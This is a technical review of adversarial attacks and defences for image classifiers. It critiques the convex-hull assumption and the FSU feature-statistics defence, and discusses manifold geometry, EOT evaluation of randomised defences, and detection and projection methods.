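The direct measurements of hull distance date from 2021 to 2023 and mostly concern residual networks for small images. Nobody seems to have published comparable distances for attacked images in the vision encoders of 2024 to 2026, though the calculation is feasible for larger models. In 2023, Yousefzadeh applied it to a Swin Transformer trained on ImageNet, after reducing the model's 1,536 features to 1,000. A GPU took about a tenth of a second to find an approximate nearest point in a hull.

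The assumption is unlikely to hold better in larger feature spaces. Even with only 30 features from a trained ResNet-18, about 99% of ImageNet test images were outside the hull of roughly a million training images. A newer encoder could behave differently if it confined its features to a flat space with very few dimensions, but hundreds of independently varying features would make it harder for any new image, clean or attacked, to fall inside the hull.

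## Why staying close to natural images is different from staying in the hull

The best argument for the convex-hull assumption is that attacks on adversarially trained models often look different from attacks on ordinary ones. The perturbation usually looks like faint noise when the network is ordinary, but a large enough perturbation against a robust network starts to resemble the wrong class. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, describe how researchers have used the gradients of robust classifiers to generate, denoise and repair images, although the classifiers were trained only to classify them. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) still relies on this effect, using the gradients of a PGD-trained classifier to steer an image generator towards a chosen class.

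An attack that adds real dog features to a picture of a cat might therefore keep it close to natural images. This would be a good reason for Wang and colleagues to limit their assumption to models "with certain robustness". But an image can stay close to natural images and still leave the convex hull of the training images.

### Natural images outside the hull

The overlay of a cat and a lorry is in the hull but isn't a natural image. The CIFAR-10 test images are natural photographs, yet they fall outside the training hull.

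Suppose, for example, that the natural images are the points of a circle of radius 1, and the clean set contains 12 of them, evenly spaced. Their hull is a 12-sided polygon that meets the circle only at its corners, so every other natural image is outside it. Halfway between two neighbouring corners, the circle is 0.034 from the polygon. With 100 clean points the gap shrinks to 0.0005, but no finite number of points closes it.

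A step of 0.1 along the tangent from the clean point at (1, 0) ends at (1, 0.1), which is outside the polygon but only 0.005 from the circle. A step of the same length towards the centre ends at (0.9, 0), which is inside the polygon but 0.1 from the circle. So the step that leaves the hull is the one that keeps the image nearly natural. Moving exactly along the circle also leaves the polygon, because the arcs between its corners lie outside it.

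The hull and the manifold are the same only if the manifold is convex, like a filled rectangle, and the clean images include its corners. The one-dimensional curve that Balestriero and colleagues wound around a simplex is an extreme example of the two differing, because membership in the hull depends on the dimension of the hull rather than that of the curve.

Two-dimensional drawings tend to make points outside a hull look as if they are inside it. Balestriero and colleagues also drew all the corners of an eight-dimensional cube in two dimensions, using eight popular methods. Each corner is outside the hull of the others, but in the drawings many appeared to lie among the rest.

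### Attacks that leave the manifold

A common explanation of adversarial examples is that attacks push images off the data manifold, into regions where the classifier has seen no data. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) model each class as a k-dimensional manifold in d-dimensional space. They define a tube around each manifold that contains every point within ε of it. An adversarial example is a point in one class's tube that the classifier assigns to another class. The tube has all d dimensions, so a classifier can classify every natural image correctly and still misclassify most of the points around them.

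Adversarial training covers only the balls of radius ε around the N training images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for small enough ε, these balls fill at most a share of the tube that is roughly

(2π/(d − k))^(k/2) · ε^k · N/V,

where V is the manifold's k-dimensional volume. For a flat manifold with 10 dimensions in the 3,072-dimensional pixel space, their formulas give a share below four trillionths, even with enough training images to put one within ε of every natural image. The theorem doesn't predict how a network behaves outside the balls, where it may still generalise well. In this flat example, the hull of the training images lies within the manifold's own flat space, so almost every point of the tube is outside the hull too.

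*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, by Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, proposes that during training the decision boundary first settles close to the whole image manifold, then forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. In this model, the shortest way across the boundary is roughly perpendicular to the manifold, like the step up from the table top in the earlier example. The paper criticises a picture much like the one behind Wang and colleagues' argument, in which an attack moves an image towards the nearest images of another class.

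To test this, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, to approximate the manifold near each image. They then split PGD perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the part along the manifold was small and barely changed the network's scores, although it made visual sense. In one attack that changed the predicted class from plane to ship, this part colored the ground blue like the sea. The perpendicular part looked like noise and was almost enough to change the class by itself.

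Papers from 2026 still describe ordinary attacks as leaving the manifold. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) attributes most of an ordinary perturbation to off-manifold components and tries to suppress them. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports that attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, shift its image features towards directions that clean features rarely use. However, its formula for the best attack multiplies each component of the features by λ/(λ + σ²), where λ is a positive constant and σ² is the variance of the clean features in that direction, so every component shrinks. Features that leave the manifold this way do not necessarily leave the hull.

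### Attacks that stay on the manifold

Attacks can also succeed without leaving the manifold. Nobody knows the exact manifold of natural images, so Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, used two approximations. The first turns an image into a short code with a generative model, perturbs the code with PGD, and turns the result back into an image. The table gives each network's accuracy under ordinary PGD and under this version:

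| Dataset | Training | Ordinary PGD | On-manifold PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Against ordinary PGD | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | Against on-manifold PGD | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Against ordinary PGD | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Against on-manifold PGD | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.26% |
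| ImageNet | Against ordinary PGD | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| ImageNet | Against on-manifold PGD | 0.03% | 27.53% |

Training against one kind of attack gives little protection from the other. The figures don't show which attack is stronger for a given amount of change, because one is limited in how much it can change the pixels and the other in how much it can change the code. Xiao and colleagues note that the decoded image can be far from the original.

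The second approximation still limits the perturbation's L2 norm in pixel space, but also restricts the perturbation to the directions in which training images of the same class vary most. Attacks within the 500 directions of greatest variance reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 12%, compared with 22% for attacks within the 500 directions of least variance.

The results for an adversarially trained network are harder to interpret. With 1,000 directions, Xiao and colleagues report accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43%. They assign the lower figure to the low-variance directions, which contradicts their conclusion and is probably a slip. Both figures are below the 73.22% they report for PGD in all directions. With equal budgets, a restricted attack can't beat the best unrestricted one, so either the budgets differed or the unrestricted attack was too weak.

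Attacks of this second kind can easily leave the hull, because they can move an image either way along each direction.

Xiao and colleagues also analysed two Gaussian classes whose manifold they knew exactly. An on-manifold attack raises the loss by a finite amount, whereas an ordinary attack can raise it without limit by moving in directions in which the data never vary. In a simplified version of adversarial training, the model learns to expect more variance than the clean data have. It multiplies the variance λ in each direction by

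½ + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/(Lλ) + ¼),

where a larger L stands for a smaller perturbation. The factor is 1.02 when Lλ is 100 and about 110 when Lλ is 0.01. Adversarial training therefore adapts mainly to low-variance directions, which would explain why it neglects attacks along the manifold.

Real images showed a similar pattern. Attacking MNIST and CIFAR-10 images on adversarially trained networks raised the smallest eigenvalues of the image set, which measure its spread in the directions of least variation. The weight matrix in the repaired proof, whose columns sum to 1, can't raise any of these eigenvalues, so no such matrix could have produced the attacked images. This result doesn't rule out the convex-hull assumption itself, which doesn't require the columns to sum to 1.

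### Why the gradients of robust models follow the manifold

Srinivas and colleagues explain the meaningful gradients by comparing a model's reactions to two kinds of noise. At each image x, they split a random perturbation u into a part along the manifold's tangent space and a part u_off at right angles to it. A model f, which here computes a single class score, is off-manifold robust to degree ρ if

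mean of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ≤ ρ · mean of (f(x + u) − f(x))².

A small ρ means that the off-manifold part of the noise causes little of the change in the score. Their second definition concerns the gradient ∇f. If P projects a vector onto the tangent space, the gradient is aligned with the manifold to degree ρ if

‖∇f − P∇f‖² ≤ ρ · ‖∇f‖².

Their theorem states that the two properties are equivalent, with the same ρ, for Gaussian noise whose size shrinks to zero. A tiny perturbation u changes the score by about ∇f · u. If each coordinate of the noise has variance s², the mean square of this change is s²‖∇f‖². For the off-manifold part of the noise alone, it is s²‖∇f − P∇f‖², so both definitions compare the same two quantities. For larger noise, the result would also depend on the manifold's curvature.

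In the table-top example, the classifier x + 5z has the gradient (1, 0, 5). The z component points off the table and makes up 25/26, or 96%, of the gradient's squared length. If robust training cuts the coefficient of z to 0.1, that share falls to about 1%.

The theorem doesn't prove that robust training has this effect, so Srinivas and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18 networks with several methods, including adversarial training, and varied the strength of each. They estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder, then added noise of a fixed size either along the manifold or at right angles to it and measured how much each network's output changed.

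Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to off-manifold noise. As the training became stronger, this sensitivity fell steadily, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same. With even stronger training, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply. Srinivas and colleagues compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and found that they looked most natural in the middle range, where the networks were accurate and mainly ignored off-manifold noise.

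A plausible reason is that a classifier must be sensitive to changes along the manifold to tell the classes apart. Sensitivity in other directions isn't needed for accuracy on clean images, so robust training reduces it first. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved this rigorously. The result also fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained networks resisted ordinary attacks but remained vulnerable to attacks along the manifold.

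*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites this account as a reason to use adversarially trained networks when searching for realistic paths from one image to another.

### What "with certain robustness" adds

Robust training seems to make attacks more like differences between natural images. Shamir and colleagues expect the same from their model, in which adversarial training deepens the dimples in the decision boundary. The boundary is then farther away perpendicular to the image manifold, so the best attack runs partly along the manifold. This makes it more plausible that attacked images stay *near* the hull. But an attacked image is inside the hull only if its perturbation is a sum of fades towards other clean images with no negative coefficients, and alignment with the manifold doesn't determine the signs of those coefficients.

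A linear model shows why. Srinivas and colleagues point out that if training penalises the length of w in f(x) = w · x, then w = Σ αⱼxⱼ, so the gradient lies exactly in the span of the training images. The αⱼ can have either sign, however. Suppose that cats have the label 1 and dogs −1, that training minimises the squared error, and that the model also has an unpenalised constant term. Then the αⱼ sum to zero, and each is proportional to the label of image j minus its score. The penalty pulls scores towards the middle, so αⱼ is usually positive for cats and negative for dogs. An L2 attack on the cat xᵢ moves it along

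−w = Σ (−αⱼ)(xⱼ − xᵢ).

Like any perturbation that stays in the hull, this one is a sum of fades, but its coefficients are positive for most dogs and negative for most other cats. If no image lies in the affine span of the others, as is typical of a small set, only these coefficients produce the perturbation, and a single negative one puts the attacked cat outside the hull. In a large set, other coefficients might produce the same perturbation without any being negative, but the alignment of the gradient gives no reason to expect this.

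*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adds the difference between two generated images to the original image. Adding a difference in this way can produce a point outside the convex hull. For example, in the triangle with corners A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0, 4), adding C − A to B gives (4, 4), which is well outside the triangle.

Backgrounds cause another problem. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the gradient of an ideal classifier highlights only the part of an image that reveals its class and ignores the rest. Suppose an attack changes the cat in a photograph but leaves the background exactly as it was. If the result were in the hull, the fades towards other photographs would have to cancel out in the background, so

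Σ cⱼ(bⱼ − bᵢ) = 0, with every cⱼ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0,

where bⱼ is the part of photograph j that covers the same background pixels. Dividing by the sum of the cⱼ shows that bᵢ would have to be a convex combination of the other bⱼ. This is very unlikely for a varied background, since hardly any test images are in the training hull even when Balestriero and colleagues keep only 147 values of each. So an attack that changed only the object, as the gradient of an ideal classifier would suggest, would almost certainly leave the hull.

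L∞ attacks also lose some of the gradient's alignment with the manifold, because FGSM and the usual form of PGD use only the signs of the gradient's entries. With the coefficient of z at 0.1, only 1% of the gradient's squared length points off the table, but FGSM moves the image as far up as sideways. If the entries of a gradient follow a bell curve, about 36% of the squared length of an FGSM step is at right angles to the gradient, and that part need not lie along the manifold.

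Current robust models are also far from ideal. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and followed a network's gradient until it assigned the image to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They did this many times for each class of 18 CIFAR-10 networks and measured the effective dimension of the resulting images as

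(Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ²,

where the λₖ are the variances along the main directions of the set. This equals 1 if all the variance lies in one direction, and 3,072 if it is equal in all of them.

Natural images of one class have an effective dimension of about 10. The images that an ordinary network classifies with high confidence as that class have an effective dimension of about 3,060, and for the most robust networks it is still about 250. Even for those networks, most of the images look like noise, and recognisable ones appear only for a few classes, such as horse, dog and deer in one of the networks. The images' main directions of variation match those of natural images only slightly better than chance. The images were generated by starting from noise, so they don't show where a small attack on a photograph ends up.

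Even a perturbation that followed the variation among natural images could leave the hull. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes a method for robustness to natural changes, such as a slightly larger lesion in an X-ray. The method adds Gaussian noise to an image, with more noise in the directions in which similar images vary more. The noise is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one, so if the image is a corner of the hull, at least half of the noisy copies fall outside.

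### Digits with less contrast

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, changed the contrast and brightness of MNIST test digits before attacking them. They replaced each pixel value x with αx + β, on a scale from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white. The digits remained easy to recognise, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network still classified them correctly. Zhang and colleagues then ran Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack on the altered digits. They counted a success if no pixel changed by more than 0.3, or by more than 0.3α under a stricter rule that allows for the lower contrast:

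| α | β | Accuracy before the attack | Attack success, limit 0.3 | Attack success, limit 0.3α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.70% | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.30% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 98.4% | 98.60% | 82.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

Zhang and colleagues call these weak regions blind spots. They contain valid images that are unlike the training images, so adversarial training has not made the network robust there. Among unaltered test images, the attack succeeded more often on those farther from their five nearest training images in feature space. But this distance was almost the same for the altered digits as for the originals, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart.

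The altered digits are outside the training hull even before the attack. With α = 0.7 and β = 0, black pixels rise from −0.5 to −0.35, including the 65 pixels that are black in every MNIST image. The change in those 65 pixels puts each digit at least 0.15 × √65, or about 1.2, from the hull.

With β = 0, an altered digit is a blend of 70% of the original and 30% of a plain grey image whose pixels are all 0. If the clean set contained the original test digits and that grey image, every digit altered this way would be in its hull. The network would still be the same, and the attack would succeed just as often.

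## The defence derived from the assumption and how it was tested

Wang and colleagues derive a defence from the convex-hull assumption, a module called Feature Statistics with Uncertainty (FSU) that adds random variation to feature means and standard deviations inside a network. FSU raised accuracy by more than 60 percentage points against some attacks but barely changed it against AutoAttack. Much of this difference probably comes from how the attacks handle randomness.

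### How the module rebuilds a feature map

The module sits after one hidden layer of an image classifier. For each image in a batch, every channel of that layer produces a grid of activations z, called a feature map. The module first computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature map. For each channel, it then measures how much these two numbers vary over the batch, which gives one standard deviation for the means, S_μ, and another for the standard deviations, S_σ. Next, it draws two random numbers, e₁ and e₂, from a standard normal distribution for each image and channel, and sets

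μ̂ = μ + α · e₁ · S_μ

σ̂ = σ + β · e₂ · S_σ.

The constants α and β control the strength of the noise. Finally, the module rebuilds the feature map as

ẑ = σ̂ · (z − μ)/σ + μ̂.

The fraction (z − μ)/σ is the feature map's pattern, with its overall level and contrast removed. The module therefore gives each channel a new level and contrast but normally keeps its pattern.

For example, a batch might have two images, each with one channel of four activations, and α = β = 1. The first image has activations 1, 3, 1, 3, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The second has 3, 9, 3, 9, with mean 6 and standard deviation 3. The standard deviation of the two means is S_μ = 2, and that of the two standard deviations is S_σ = 1. If the random draws for the first image are e₁ = 0.5 and e₂ = −0.4, its new mean is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 and its new standard deviation is 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6. The rebuilt activations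 are 2.4, 3.6, 2.4, 3.6.

The formula allows σ̂ to be negative. In this example, that happens when e₂ falls below −1, which occurs in about 16% of draws. The pattern then flips, so high activations become low ones. Negative values are rarer in channels where σ is large compared with S_σ.

The amount of noise added to an image depends on the other images in its batch. An image on its own gets none, because S_μ and S_σ are then zero. A batch filled with copies of one image also gets none, so an attacker who controls the whole batch could stop the module from adding noise.

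### Wider statistics are not restored statistics

The module follows from the three propositions. If attacks reduce how much feature means and standard deviations vary between images, a defence could increase that variation again. Wang and colleagues prove that resampling does this. With α = 1, it roughly doubles the variance of the feature means.

However, the noise doesn't return each image to its own clean values. Suppose an attack moves every feature mean 20% of the way towards the batch average. The variance falls to 0.8² = 64% of its clean value, and noise with α = 0.75 brings it back to 100%. But because the noise is unrelated to the direction in which each image moved, the average squared error of the means, compared with their clean values, rises from 4% of the clean variance to 40%. Multiplying each mean's difference from the batch average by 1.25 would have restored every mean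 exactly.

The noise also averages zero, so it doesn't correct the fall in average standard deviation that Wang and colleagues measured. The module runs on clean images too, whose statistics haven't shrunk.

Wang and colleagues offer a second explanation, based on individual activations. Activations far from the mean of their feature map receive more noise, and in the MNIST examples these are the points that carry the most information about the digit. Their variance formula for a given image contains the factors 1 + α² and 1 + β² instead of the α² and β² that follow from the definitions above, and it attaches each constant to the wrong statistic. The corrected formula still gives more noise to activations far from the mean, but this doesn't imply that the noise makes those points easier to recognise.

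### Results for networks with ordinary training

In the first experiments, Wang and colleagues trained networks on clean images only, with the module active during training, attacks and prediction, and α = β = 1. They used LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, for MNIST, and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The L∞ budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the others. The table compares accuracy with that of the same kind of network without the module:

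| Dataset | Clean, without | Clean, with | FGSM, without | FGSM, with | PGD, without | PGD, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.20% | 99.16% | 13.59% | 90.57% | 0.67% | 82.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.24% | 91.56% | 15.56% | 81.05% | 5.27% | 68.98% |
| SVHN | 96.09% | 96.14% | 34.38% | 84.11% | 8.84% | 78.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.01% | 72.96% | 16.16% | 43.51% | 8.32% | 37.00% |

For CIFAR-10, PGD ran for ten steps. The module increased training time by about 5%, from 6,826 to 7,152 seconds, whereas adversarial training usually takes several times as long as ordinary training.

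Wang and colleagues also counted how often resampling changed the network's decision. On CIFAR-10, it changed the decision for 82.04% of the PGD-attacked images but only 7.68% of the clean ones. About 81% of the changes on attacked images were to the correct class, which accounts for nearly all of the 68.98%. On clean CIFAR-100 images, resampling changed 22.77% of decisions, although accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

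The network's CIFAR-10 accuracy is higher than that of most adversarially trained models, but it was measured against ten steps of PGD, while theirs was measured against AutoAttack, a much stronger attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 98 such models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 is 53.44%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness of their naturally trained networks "decreases dramatically" against AutoAttack and Carlini and Wagner's attack, so they turned to adversarially trained models, either adding the module at test time or using it to fine-tune them.

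### Carlini and Wagner's attack

The first of these methods produced the largest gain. Wang and colleagues switched the module on in the adversarially trained MLCAT-WP model for CIFAR-10 during both the attack and prediction, without retraining the model. Accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack rose from 0.5% to 83.7%.

The 0.5% is suspiciously low for a robust model. An L2 change of length 8/255 can't alter any colour value by more than 8/255, so it also fits within the L∞ budget that such models are trained to resist. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models typically classify around half the test images correctly even under strong attacks with that budget. So the attack almost certainly used longer perturbations, and the 8/255 that Wang and colleagues give as its strength wasn't a limit on their L2 length.

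An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation should succeed against nearly any classifier, since it could gradually turn an image of a cat into one of a dog. The figure of 0.5% is therefore normal even for an adversarially trained model, and is little evidence of how robust the model is to small changes. With the module, the attack must have stopped too early for most images, because perturbations large enough to fool the network certainly exist.

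The attack's confidence setting is a likely reason. Wang and colleagues set it to zero, so the attacked image ends up just across the decision boundary, and new noise can move it back to the correct side when the network classifies it again. This is an inference from the attack's design, since Wang and colleagues didn't measure each image's distance from the boundary. It fits Zhou and colleagues' finding in *USAD* that attacked images are typically unstable under perturbations.

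An attacker can counter this by raising the confidence setting, which pushes the image farther past the boundary. If the noise changes the difference between the two scores by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, an image exactly on the boundary crosses back half the time, but one that is 2 units past it crosses back about 2.3% of the time.

The same calculation suggests that something else contributed to the 83.7%, because symmetric noise near a flat boundary would send back only about half of the images. The boundary could be curved so that most of the surrounding space belongs to the correct class. The way the attack records successes may also contribute. If it tests each candidate perturbation with a single draw of noise, it can record a success that was due to chance. A perturbation that fools the network in 1% of draws is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.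 The attack would then keep that perturbation, even though the network would classify the image correctly in 99% of later draws.

One CIFAR-100 result supports the idea that the attack failed to optimise. Accuracy with the module was 59.0% under attack and 58.8% on clean images. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a properly optimised attack shouldn't raise accuracy except by chance. The 0.2-point difference could be chance, but even then the attack had almost no effect on accuracy.

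These explanations leave open why naturally trained networks with the module lost much of their robustness to Carlini and Wagner's attack, even though they also added noise at prediction. Perhaps training with the noise made their scores less sensitive to it, so fewer attacked images returned.

### Attacks that average over the noise

A gradient attack on a randomised network works out its direction from one draw of noise, but the network classifies the result with another. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation that works on average over many draws. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applies a method for finding one, Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If t is the random part of the defence and f is the classifier, then

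∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))],

where E is the average over all draws. The gradient of the average output is the average of the gradients, which an attacker can estimate by sampling several draws at each step.

Suppose the true average gradient at one pixel is 0.1 and noise gives individual gradients a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient has the correct sign 54% of the time. The average of 100 gradients has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is correct 84% of the time. FGSM and PGD with an L∞ budget move each pixel according to this sign, so many of their moves would be nearly random without averaging.

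Averaging should be especially effective against FSU. For a given image and batch, the average rebuilt feature map is the original one, because the noise in both statistics averages to zero. If the layers after the module were all linear, the average scores would equal those of the network without the module, and an attacker could recover that network's gradients by averaging. Real networks aren't linear, so the match would be only approximate.

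Randomised defences have a poor record against such tests. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), EOT reduces the accuracy of networks protected by random transformations to 0%. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) re-examined defences that randomly transform the input image. One of them, Barrage of Random Transforms, had reportedly achieved 24 times the accuracy of adversarial training. Another defence came second in a 2017 competition, but its original evaluation had not considered an attacker who knew the transformations.

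*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) reports that checks for misleading gradients had by then become a requirement in research on random defences. It also notes that EOT's averaging improves the estimate of the gradient at the current image but gives no information about the gradient after the next step. Withstanding EOT is therefore a minimum requirement, and a defence that meets it could still fail against a better search.

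Wang and colleagues kept the module active during attacks, so the gradients passed through it. But they don't report averaging over several draws, so their figures for FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack are best read as upper limits on the accuracy that the module can preserve. This matters particularly for the 68.98% under PGD. Because PGD uses its budget to go past the boundary, a poor gradient estimate is a more likely explanation for that figure than images that barely cross the boundary.

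RobustBench excludes models with random elements from its leaderboard because, according to its rules, such defences often make gradient attacks harder without substantially improving robustness, except when they offer provable guarantees. FSU offers no such guarantee.

### Fine-tuning and AutoAttack

Wang and colleagues' AutoAttack results come from models fine-tuned with the module. One was MAIL-TRADES, a variant of TRADES that gives more weight to training images near a decision boundary. Its accuracy was 46.82% without the module and between 45.41% and 47.10% with it. The best version gained 0.28 percentage points, or 28 of the 10,000 test images, and the worst lost 1.41 points.

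The fine-tuning method adds noise only in the direction of an attack, whereas the noise added at test time is symmetric. For each clean image, the method creates an attacked version and compares the feature means and standard deviations of the two, channel by channel. If the attack lowered a channel's mean, say from 2 to 1.8, the method draws only zero or negative noise for that mean, so the noise can lower it further but can't raise it. If the attack raised the mean, the method draws only zero or positive noise. It treats standard deviations the same way. The model then trains on the clean, attacked and rebuilt examples together.

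The fine-tuning version makes the attack's shift larger instead of undoing it, and Wang and colleagues compare its effect to that of a stronger attack during training. This is a reasonable form of adversarial training, but the argument that a defence should restore lost variation doesn't justify it.

Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results to a loss of directional information under targeted attacks, which push an image towards a specific wrong class. A mean and a standard deviation summarise a feature map in two numbers, without recording which activations the attack changed or which class it targeted. The module's formula supports this explanation, because the pattern (z − μ)/σ passes through it unchanged apart from an occasional flip. If an attack has put evidence for "dog" into that pattern, changing the channel's mean and standard deviation won't reliably remove it.

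The way the attacks stop seems to explain the contrast with the 83.7% better than targeting does. Carlini and Wagner also designed their attack around a target class, so targeting alone could explain the contrast only if Wang and colleagues ran that attack without one. AutoAttack's two versions of PGD keep raising their loss within the full budget, so they are less likely to leave an image where a little noise can restore the correct label. AutoAttack also counts an image as misclassified if any of its four attacks succeeds.

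The comparison is also weak because the two results come from different models and different uses of the module. A cleaner test would apply both attacks to the same model with the module switched on during prediction, averaging over the noise in each case.

The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison, a very large network called MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, reaches 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its AutoAttack accuracy is about 28 points above the best MAIL-TRADES result with FSU. Most of this gap is not due to FSU, since MAIL-TRADES was already far behind before fine-tuning. Like FSU, the MeanSparse model modifies features around their means, but it removes small variations instead of adding them. It does this without randomness, by replacing activations close to the mean with the mean itself.

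### Whether success would support the assumption

The evidence that FSU makes networks more robust is weak, and even if FSU worked, that would provide little support for the convex-hull assumption. The module uses only the means and standard deviations of a batch, not the hull, the weights or the matrix W, so its formulas would be the same if every attacked image lay outside the hull.

Resampling feature statistics also predates the assumption. Wang and colleagues took the idea from Li and colleagues, who in 2022 used random feature statistics to help networks cope with images from unfamiliar sources. That work dealt with natural differences between datasets, such as a change in image style, and did not depend on any claim about where attacked images lie.

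The measured narrowing of feature statistics is enough to motivate a module that widens them, even if the hull argument fails and something else caused the narrowing. The poor AutoAttack results don't refute the assumption, because attacked images could stay inside the hull and still be impossible to repair by adding noise to two summary numbers.

A deterministic version of the module would test the idea behind it more directly. Instead of adding noise, it could stretch each image's feature mean and standard deviation away from the batch average by a fixed factor. A factor of √2 would double their variance, as the noise does on average when α = β = 1. If lost variation makes attacked images hard to classify, the stretched version should help about as much as the random one. If only the random version helps, the benefit comes from the noise. Researchers could also test the stretched version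 with ordinary gradient attacks, without averaging over random noise.

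## What the assumption would imply for other attacks and defences

The feature-statistics module works the same way wherever attacked images lie, but other methods depend on their position. If the assumption of Wang and colleagues were true, moving attacked images onto the hull would leave them unchanged, and training on blends of clean images should protect a network well. Attackers could search over the weights of such blends instead of pixel values. Defenders might also seem able to recognise an attacked image by checking whether it lies in the hull.

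### Detecting attacks by their position

All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the convex hull of the training images. If attacks moved them inside, checking whether an image is in the hull would detect every attack, with no false alarms on the test set.

But the assumption doesn't imply this. It places the attacked image in a hull that includes the image's own clean original, and the defender has only the training images, not that original. At a budget of 8/255, probably no more than 5% of test images are close enough to the training hull for an attack to move them into it. The membership test would therefore miss nearly all attacks even if the assumption were true.

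Measuring the distance to the training hull wouldn't help much either. If every attack moved its image straight towards the hull by the full 443 units, the average distance would fall from 1,360 to about 917. But the distances of clean images have a standard deviation of roughly 320 to 560, so the best threshold would still misclassify about a quarter to a third of the images.

Yousefzadeh's *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* proposes a feature-space detector. The detector treats an image as suspicious if it is close to a decision boundary and also inside or very close to the training hull. It makes sense to require both, because some clean images, such as the bird among parallel wires, are near a boundary but far from the hull.

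In his experiments, a simple threshold on the distance to the boundary was enough to detect the attacked versions of all the test images, because each was closer to a boundary than any clean training or test image. A threshold on the distance to the hull would have worked poorly, since the attacked version of the second test image was farther from the hull than the clean first test image.

The threshold works well because DeepFool stops at the boundary. Yousefzadeh notes that an attack might be able to stay far from both the boundaries and the hull, and suggests studying such attacks. Staying far from the boundaries looks easy. In a network with a linear last layer, the distance from an image's features to the boundary between classes i and j is the gap between the two scores divided by ‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖, where aᵢ and aⱼ are the weights for those classes. In Yousefzadeh's network, the largest singular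 value of the last layer (the most it can stretch a vector) is 6.122, so the divisor is at most 6.122 × √2, or about 8.66. An attack that reaches a gap of 22 between the top two scores therefore ends at least 2.5 from every boundary, about as far as the first two clean test images. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a confidence setting that sets a minimum for this gap.

Detectors that catch standard attacks have often failed once attackers knew about them and optimised against them too.

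### Moving images onto the hull

Projection replaces a point with the nearest point of the hull, so a point already inside does not change. If the assumption were true, projecting attacked images onto the hull of the clean set would have no effect. A defence based on projection can therefore work only if attacks move images out of the hull.

Zhao and Cho (2018), in *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, built a defence on this idea. They wanted to bring images that had left the data manifold back to it, and used small convex hulls in feature space as local approximations of the manifold. Their network classifies an image x in four steps:

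1. A separate, pretrained network computes features for x, and a search engine uses them to find the K most similar images in a stored set. K is 5 or 10. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the stored set is the training set.
2. The main network computes features φ(x) for the image and φ(x₁), …, φ(x_K) for its neighbours. The hull of the neighbours' features is the region onto which the network moves the image.
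3. The network gives each neighbour a score βₖ = φ(xₖ)ᵀ U φ(x), where U is a matrix learned in training. It turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, αₖ = exp(βₖ) / Σ exp(βⱼ).
4. The final classifier receives only the blend Σ αₖφ(xₖ).

With two neighbours and scores of 1 and 0, for example, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Zhao and Cho chose learned weights because they considered exact projection too computationally demanding. The weighted average is always inside the hull but is usually not the nearest point to φ(x), so the step generally moves even a point that is already in the hull. The defence could therefore have an effect even if the assumption were true.

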